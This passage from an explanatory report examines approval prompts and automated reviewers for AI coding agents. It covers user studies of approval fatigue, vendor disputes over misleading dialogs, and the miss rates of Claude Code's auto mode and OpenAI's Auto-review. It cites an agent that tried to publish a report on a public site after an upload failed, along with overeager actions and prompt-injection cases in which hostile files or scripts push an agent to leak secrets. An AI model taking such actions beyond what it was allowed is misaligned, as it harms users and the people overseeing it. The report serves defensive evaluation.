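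Hossain and colleagues tested whether the screen helps by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on harmful requests and six on legitimate ones, for a total of 960. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer approves.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
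|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's instruction and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

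With the conventional prompt, participants approved more than half of the harmful requests, a rate that estimates $f$ in the risk formula. The ledger cut this rate by more than half, but participants still approved nearly one in four harmful requests, even though the evidence was on the screen and they knew their task was to review requests. With the ledger, they also took about twice as long and refused more legitimate requests.

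Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The ledger's advantage over the full log, which contained the same facts, is much less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Even if all those decisions were independent of each other, the usual 95% range would be

$$0.083 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.242 \times 0.758}{120} + \frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{120}} \approx 0.083 \pm 0.114$$

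The ledger could therefore be anywhere from about 20 points better than the log to 3 points worse. The decisions weren't independent, because one careless person affects six of them. After allowing for this and for differences between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger is 7.9 points better, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. They describe the analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

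By the same simple arithmetic, a larger study would need about 455 harmful requests per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. That would take 76 people per interface instead of 20, and probably more because each person's decisions tend to be similar.

The ledger also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where it should have been most useful. People approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

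Half of the requests in the study were harmful, and in real use the share would be far smaller. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are harmful and people approve at the same rates as in the study. With the ledger, users would stop about three more of the ten than with the conventional prompt, but they would also refuse 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours deciding. That could be worth it for bank transfers, but few people would put up with it for every command in a software project. Approval rates in real use would probably differ too, because people who rarely see an attack tend to look less carefully.

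The participants saw correct statements about each action's consequences, which a working product might not always provide. In a separate test, the monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. A wrong statement could do more damage than a missing one, because a user who has learned to rely on the summary may not check the history. The ledger therefore links each statement to the recorded steps behind it, but nobody has yet tested whether people would catch an error that way.

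### Whose fault a misleading dialog is

The cloud security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that six coding agents could change files outside the user's project, in several cases after the user approved an edit that looked harmless. The agents' makers disagreed about whether this was a flaw in their products.

Google, Amazon and Cursor fixed it between 22 May and 5 June 2026. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but not announced a fix when Wiz published its findings on 8 July. Anthropic rejected the report, replying that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". The user had confirmed that he trusted the folder when he started Claude Code there, and had then approved the edit. Anthropic's documentation similarly makes users responsible for checking proposed code and commands before they approve them.

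Anthropic later told Wiz that an internal review had led it to add a warning about such edits to Claude Code on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. Anthropic says the warning first appeared in version 2.1.32, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as having the problem, so the two accounts don't quite fit. Wiz agrees that newer versions show a warning. It is still disputed whether a maker owes users a fix the next time a dialog proves misleading.

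Anthropic reasonably argues that a user who trusts a malicious project folder has let an attacker's code into his working environment, and that the attacker has other ways to harm him, including an ordinary setup script. If every bad result of an approved action counted as a vulnerability, the agent's maker would be responsible for user decisions it can't control.

The argument is weaker for the approval itself. Someone who agrees to a change in one file hasn't agreed to a change in another, and even a careful reviewer can't see a destination that the dialog doesn't show. Anthropic's documentation also lists explicit approval among its protections against prompt injection. Hostile text often sits in a project that the user has already trusted, so approval protects against it only if the dialog also works there.

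Amazon's response to a related flaw shows a different view, that trusting a project folder doesn't mean approving every program the project tries to start. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from the company's cloud division, covers the mismatch and a second problem, in which opening a malicious project could make Amazon's coding assistant run commands automatically. AWS treated the second problem as a vulnerability even though it arose only if the user had trusted the project. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repaired version warns developers about an untrusted MCP server (an outside program that supplies tools to an agent) and lets them reject its command before it runs.

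However, the repairs don't show that these companies regard an approval dialog as a security boundary. AWS describes the mismatch as a missing check that let a file path lead outside the trusted project. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, classifies Cursor's problem as a sandbox failure. Both companies were repairing a technical limit, and it is less clear what they would do about a dialog that misdescribed an action within that limit.

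### Microsoft's two answers

Microsoft has faced a similar question for nearly 20 years with its own consent dialog, User Account Control, which it doesn't treat as a security boundary. Neowin's *Microsoft* quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, as saying in the Windows Vista era that possible attacks, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". The reason was that Microsoft had deliberately left some openings to keep existing programs working and make the system easier to use.

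Microsoft's position goes further than Anthropic's in one respect. Microsoft declined to promise fixes even when a program gained administrator rights without the user's approval, whereas Anthropic's argument relied on the user having approved. But less of the user's own data depended on Microsoft's dialog, because an ordinary program could already read the user's documents without it. For an unsandboxed coding agent in Manual mode, the approval prompt may be the only thing protecting those documents from a misled model.

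Microsoft has since designed a replacement, Administrator Protection, which it presents as a "new security boundary". The new system uses a hidden, separate account for tasks that need administrator rights. Ordinary programs run under the user's own account, so they no longer share a profile with privileged ones. Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found nine bypasses while Microsoft was developing the system, and Microsoft fixed them all. In June 2026 Microsoft published another bypass as a vulnerability, which it doesn't normally do for bypasses of User Account Control. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the vulnerability's severity as high.

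Petri's undated report *Researchers Disclose Design Flaws in Windows 11 Administrator Protection* describes the feature as still in testing and available only to some users.

Microsoft could make the new promise only because it had put a real separation behind the dialog. Agent makers could make a comparable promise about effect binding, since engineers can test whether the action that ran was the one the user approved. They could also make one about trusted rendering, at least for actions whose effects software can list completely, such as emails and payments. Neither promise would cover a user who reads an accurate description of a harmful action and approves it anyway. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly exclude that case from what Agent Step-Up is meant to prevent.

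## How people decide when an agent asks

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its approval prompts. The company links this to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. People probably do tire of the prompts, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many attacks they approve. Nearly all prompts concern harmless actions, so even a reviewer who read every command and refused every attack would approve most prompts.

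### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers approve 55% of harmful requests and 91.7% of harmless ones, the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured with a conventional prompt. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $q$ the share of harmful requests that people approve, and $b$ the share of harmless requests that they approve. The overall approval rate is

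$$A = hq + (1 - h)b$$

With these numbers, $A$ is 91.66%. If the same reviewers caught every attack, $q$ would be zero and $A$ would be 91.61%. Nobody could detect that difference in a company's usage data, even though more than half of the attacks succeed in the first case and none succeed in the second.

Counting refusals doesn't help much either. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, these reviewers would refuse about 83 of the harmless ones, and would refuse the harmful one a little less than half the time. Only about 0.5% of refusals would involve an attack. For the other refusals, the user might have wanted a different command or changed his mind about the task.

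If an agent asks about every risky action, $q$ equals $f$, the risk formula's term for the chance that the barrier fails. Measuring $q$ requires knowing which requests are harmful, and that usually means planting harmful ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer approval figure of 97% and contrasted it with the plans that Claude Code can present before starting a task, 39% of which users reject. The contrast shows that users are willing to refuse, but they can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it. A plan sets out many choices in ordinary language, so it gives users much more to disagree with than a command to run the project's tests does.

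Neither percentage covers actions that triggered no prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users who are tired of prompts may therefore not appear in the approval figures at all.

### Planting a dangerous command

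Anthropic has also measured $q$ directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, and the other 86% approved the command. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

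The result may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have cared less than usual. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a competent attacker would try to make a malicious command look routine. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. An independent replication would be valuable and shouldn't be hard to arrange.

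The study also gives the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in a coding agent. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop could come from differences between testers, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. But 50 prompts is not an extreme number, since Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from its prompts.

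Players of an online game did much better. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes a game in which people have one minute to approve or refuse an agent's commands. In more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed one threat in three, and fatigue was measurable within the minute. The players were self-selected and in a hurry, so the exact rate is a poor estimate of how often people miss threats at work.

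Still, across the three studies, people approved a larger share of attacks when they had less reason to look for them. The game's players were hunting for dangerous commands and approved about a third of them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who knew they were reviewing requests, approved 55%. Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to expect an attack and approved 86%. The people, prompts and threats all differed, so the order could be a coincidence. But it would make sense if people mostly find attacks when they are looking for them, and programmers trying to finish a feature usually aren't looking for attacks.

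People can miss threats even when they are paying attention, because some requests are ambiguous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* discusses a request to read a settings file for the user's shell. The request exposes secrets if the user keeps access keys in that file, as many people do, but may otherwise be harmless. The game's author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous in this way because players lacked the information to judge them.

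### Noticing a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice that an attacker has manipulated their agent. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and answering email. Each of the 303 participants worked through three scenarios with an already manipulated agent. In the hiring scenario, for example, the agent gave a skewed ranking of the candidates. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

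Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly. The 8.6% is an overestimate because it includes people who answered "unsure".

Li and colleagues found that most participants noticed no attack, but the exact percentages need some caution. They describe three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. They also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, but give 14.1% for all groups together. Perhaps the lower percentages are for single tasks, and the 85 are people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

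HAT-Lab mainly tested whether people notice a problem in an agent's work or behaviour, often with nothing to point them to it, rather than how they answer approval prompts. An approval prompt stops the user at the risky action and names it, so the 8.6% figure is a poor estimate of how many attacks people would refuse at a prompt. It is more relevant to cases where no prompt appears, or where a misled agent hands over a finished report.

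Some participants got stronger warnings. Of those who saw a small reminder with each of the agent's answers, 20.0% perceived an attack. The share was 25.0% among those interrupted at a suspicious answer by a dialog they had to acknowledge. How much the interruption helped depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Perceived an attack, notice at the start | Perceived an attack, interrupting dialog |
|---|---|---|
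| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Participants could look over a cover letter in moments, but they had to work through the details of a travel comparison. The dialog also appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, an advantage that a real product might lack. A product would need a reliable way to recognise such output to avoid repeatedly interrupting people unnecessarily.

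The stronger warnings often made participants who missed the attack trust the agent more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". An approval prompt could have the same effect on users who take it as a sign that the product is protecting them.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise noticed less than others. In the group with only the initial notice, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for others. With 69 experts and 114 others, the difference amounts to a few people and could easily be chance. An experiment with programmers, described below, found the opposite.

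### What developers say they check

Most of the evidence on people who use agents at work comes from surveys. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review the code an agent writes and how they respond when the agent asks to act. These are separate checks, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

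About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 developers, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so developers who review code carefully may not be much more careful when approving actions.

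The 61% sounds worse than it is, because developers needed to report only one of the survey's seven types of action to be counted. For single types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Even 21% is a concern, because a data thief needs an agent to read a secret and then send it somewhere.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers who approve more freely also see more go wrong. Whatever the reason, the finding gives little support to the idea that publicising incidents will make users careful.

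Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive data without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to permission requests by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such answers, so the true figures are probably worse.

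In the interviews, one participant who read and answered every request called it exhausting. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent to go faster. That complaint is reasonable, because people who use an agent to save time won't spend that time checking its commands.

Most practitioners therefore seem to save their attention for certain requests. In the survey, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Two thirds were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. Wu and colleagues found that developers stepped in most often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Checking whether an action fits the task works better against an overeager or confused agent than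 against an attack that fits the task, such as the hostile setup script.

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only actions. A read-only agent can't damage a project, but most data theft starts with reading. When asked specifically about sensitive data, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to it. At an actual prompt, though, users have to recognise for themselves that a file is sensitive.

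People also hesitate to decide in advance what an agent may do. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some could write standing rules for the agent, but they mostly chose to have it ask them each time. When it asked to do something beyond its task, people usually approved. Overall, the rules stopped less of this overreach than asking about every action did.

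### Confidence without detection

A user who reads a request and finds nothing wrong may feel sure that it is safe. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable that feeling is. They had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, while smart glasses and a watch recorded their eye movements and heart rate. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the available automatic checks didn't catch.

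Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, a participant produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The advantage of experience may depend on being able to examine the code. These participants could read and run it, whereas an approval prompt may show an expert and a beginner the same uninformative script name.

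They also spent far more time than people usually spend on a prompt, averaging 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The experiment involved faulty code rather than attacks or permission requests, so its detection rate doesn't estimate $f$. Its results on confidence are more likely to apply to prompts, because people answering a prompt have even less evidence to base their confidence on.

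Participants readily noticed when the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks, and seeing a failure may have made them more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds up, a single uneventful task is enough for people to relax again, and a coding agent may make hundreds of uneventful requests between attacks.

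A product that tries to slow users down when they stop paying attention may have trouble detecting when that happens. In the sensor data, neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably separated the defects that people caught from those they missed. Time spent on the task and longer pauses without typing were better signs, though a pause could mean either that someone was thinking or that they had stepped away.

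### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may supervise their agents differently from new users. The Decoder describes Anthropic usage data showing that new users of Claude Code let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

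That reading is plausible, and 69.2% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. But the usage data compare different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The data also don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm.

Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that develop slowly. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it after the first file and lose little. Interrupting is much weaker against theft. A script can read a folder of access keys and send it elsewhere before anyone has finished reading the command, so only a decision made beforehand protects the user.

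### What browser warnings taught

Researchers studied tired users clicking through dialogs long before coding agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of Android users paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. In an online survey, 3% of respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. By then, many security experts had concluded that people ignore warnings whatever they look like.

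Devdatta Akhawe and Felt challenged that view in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Using data from Chrome and Firefox, they recorded how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings in their own browsers. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which helps prove the site is genuine, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

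Chrome users stopped at most malware warnings but ignored most certificate warnings, probably in part because the malware warnings were more accurate. Chrome showed malware and phishing warnings for sites on a list of known dangerous ones. Certificate warnings often appeared because the owner of an honest site had set it up badly, so people who ignored them usually came to no harm and learned to keep ignoring them.

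The design of the warnings also affected what people did. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, while Chrome at the time warned the user again on later visits. Akhawe and Felt considered this one possible reason for the gap between the browsers. When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, many more people heeded it, though they still didn't understand the threat well.

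An agent's approval prompt resembles the old certificate warning more than the malware warning. It usually appears because of the type of action, such as running a shell command, and not because the particular command is suspicious. Refusing is also more disruptive, because a user who refuses a setup script may have to give up the task, while someone who turns back from a suspicious website can often find what they want elsewhere.

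### What makes a prompt worth reading

If people answer rare and accurate warnings well, an agent should ask less often and have a better reason when it does. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter shows the user four in five harmful requests and one in 200 harmless ones, letting the rest run without asking. For every 1,000 requests, the user then gets about six prompts instead of 1,000, and about one in seven of those prompts is for a harmful request.

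The filter has a cost, because one attack in five now runs without anyone being asked. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands when every prompt reached them. To stop as many with the filter, users would have to refuse 17% of the harmful requests they saw:

$$0.8 \times 0.17 = 0.136$$

The testers managed about that early in their sessions, before they had answered many prompts. The filter is the better option if people read six prompts even slightly more carefully than they read a thousand. But it has to be much better than a simple list of risky commands, and an attacker will look for requests that it lets through.

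(It is the prompts that should be rare. If the attacks are rare but the prompts are constant, the user gets plenty of practice at approving and almost none at refusing.)

A user also needs to be able to check a request quickly. The HAT-Lab results suggest that interrupting the user helps much less when checking is slow. A prompt that lists an email's recipients takes seconds to compare with what the user asked for. With a long script, the user may have to either read for ten minutes or guess, and most people will guess, however insistent the prompt is. The agent's maker could instead show more useful facts about the script, or run it where a wrong guess does little damage.

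Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may simply be tired. An agent that offers to stop asking after a run of quick approvals may turn that user's inattention into a permanent allow rule. Refusals can be ambiguous too. A user who rejects a command may object to that command or to the whole approach, and unless the user can say which, the agent may try another version of an approach the user never wanted.

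Finally, a mistaken approval is less serious if the user can undo it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that were limited in what they could do, were easier to observe, or took reversible actions. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed already relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. In the risk formula, reversibility lowers the loss $L$ but does not change $f$. It also lets an agent make easily reversed changes without asking, which leaves the user more attention for changes that can't be easily reversed.

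Being able to undo an agent's actions helps with accidents, such as the file damage some users have reported, but it doesn't help with theft. Users also have to notice that something is wrong before they can undo a change, and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden defects.

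## Controls that do not wait for the user

Developers can add an automated reviewer, a sandbox or data-flow rules to an agent to protect users without asking them about every command. Data-flow rules track where information came from and restrict where the agent may send it. All three controls still leave some decisions to a person.

### Inside auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to most outside tools and file changes elsewhere go to the reviewer.

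The reviewer sees the user's messages, the standing instructions in the CLAUDE.md file, and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent might argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The Agent Step-Up tests support this choice: models caught far more attacks when they judged the action than when they relied on the agent's description of it.

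Claude Code also withholds the output of the agent's tools from the reviewer, which keeps hostile files and web pages away from it, much as Chrome does for its action checker. Anthropic gives the example of a file that contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The reviewer checks the agent's proposed action without seeing the file, and can block it simply because it would send passwords to an address the user didn't mention.

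The drawback is that the reviewer can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or made it up. When Anthropic tried showing the reviewer more, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. When it was shown only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

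The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the review and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. In many sessions the review runs on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code refuses an action if the server returns no verdict.

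After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. If the user is away, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues its other work.

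A user can overrule many refusals, but only by being specific. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) doesn't clear a block, because it doesn't name the branch. A specific approval normally covers one action. A restriction, such as "don't push", lasts until the user lifts it. However, the reviewer rereads restrictions from the conversation each time, so one can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, while a deny rule can't be lost this way.

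### What the reviewer lets through

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 8.5% | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage allows about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but it also allows some harmful ones. If 100 of every 100,000 reviewed actions are harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of them, it would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. The first stage alone would block ten more harmful actions but nearly 8,500 harmless ones, and few people would keep using a product that blocked so many.

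The 17% failure rate is for overeager actions that nobody had disguised, so it does not measure failures against attackers. Anthropic collected the 52 examples from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

The set of 52 actions is also very small. If nine got through, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%, and one more miss would have raised the measured rate by almost two percentage points. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs, but repeating the test on the same actions doesn't make the sample larger. The interval for the synthetic thefts is much narrower, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated those attacks, and real ones may succeed more or less often.

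Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The main change was to give the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

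### Compared with people

Anthropic also ran auto mode's reviewer on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 paid testers. The reviewer blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers had refused 13.6%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only six that it let through. Together, they would have stopped 89.6%, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. People who saw only a few doubtful cases might contribute more.

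Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubts that any version could protect a user when a project's normal instructions call for a malicious package. The hostile setup script could be just as hard for the reviewer to judge.

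The prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the models' own resistance left the reviewer almost nothing to stop.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging for auto mode, but people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

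Outside researchers found much worse results on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 server administration requests that had a clear goal but left unclear how much the agent was allowed to touch, or how risky the work was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped (95% range 73.8% to 87.4%).

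Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks. On those tasks, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it saw and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. A tool that makes both errors this often can't reliably decide what a vague request allows, so the sensible response would often be to ask the user.

More than a third of the actions, 93 of the 253, also never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Anthropic lets these edits through because it assumes they are easy to undo, but a project file can also control live servers, and version control won't restore a server that has already gone down. Ji and colleagues tested an early version in April. Current versions send edits to listed sensitive files and folders for review, but most project edits still skip review.

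Anthropic also designed the reviewer to treat the user's words as authority. *Ajar* (2026) reports that, in its test, auto mode allowed every tool call that the user had requested in their own message. The reviewer may therefore offer little protection against the user's own bad ideas.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer, but it reviews an action only when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions.

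OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees the agent's tool outputs and its messages to the user, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up itself, as long as it changes nothing. It may therefore be able to find out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer often can't. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's own testers found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

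In synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but the rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or tampered with data. They say many of the additional attacks it missed weren't serious enough to block.

In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review on. The full-access setting lacked both the reviewer and a sandbox, so the test can't show how much of the reduction came from the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

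Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a single retry of one exact action. The reviewer also checks that retry, treating the user's approval as evidence, and can still refuse it.

A reviewer could also learn what a particular user tends to allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share, and trained a system to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without the person's earlier choices. This could spare people many questions about ordinary data, though the answer a person would give may not be the right one.

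### What reviewers leave to people

A reviewer's hardest task is judging whether the user consented to an action. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), only the user knows whether that was supposed to include rewriting the PR's history. When the request is unclear and the answer matters, someone has to ask the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

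Claude Code keeps some prompts in auto mode. A user can require one for a class of commands, such as anything that pushes code, and some outside tools always require one. The terminal version also shows one before running a command that it detects would delete the home folder or the whole disk. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command, so an agent working overnight isn't left waiting. Codex still prompts the user directly before its agent can control an application on the screen.

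### Limits that the operating system enforces

A sandbox restricts what commands can do without anyone having to judge whether they are safe. In Claude Code's sandbox, the user decides which folders and internet domains commands may use. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces those limits on every shell command and any program it starts. The limits would apply to the hostile setup script however harmless it looked, and to anything it downloaded and ran.

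By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can still read most of the computer unless the user blocks particular folders. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections and checks each domain against a list. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, the agent instead names the hosts a command needs, and the reviewer judges the command and the hosts together. If the reviewer approves, those hosts become accessible for that command only.

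File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic notes that without network limits, a misled agent could send out the user's access keys, which it may be able to read. Without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Sandboxing also reduces the number of prompts. In Anthropic's internal testing, it reduced them by 84%, and in OpenAI's snapshot about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. These are the companies' own figures, and the reduction will vary with the work. A project that often downloads packages from new sources will reach the sandbox's limits much more frequently than one whose tools are already installed.

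Even with its sandbox turned on, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside it, and the retry may run without a prompt if an existing rule allows it. A strict setting turns these retries off, which gives firmer protection but makes some legitimate commands fail.

### Containers, virtual machines and borrowed keys

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools, outside tool servers or automatic scripts. For users who want to confine these as well, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside one isolation boundary.

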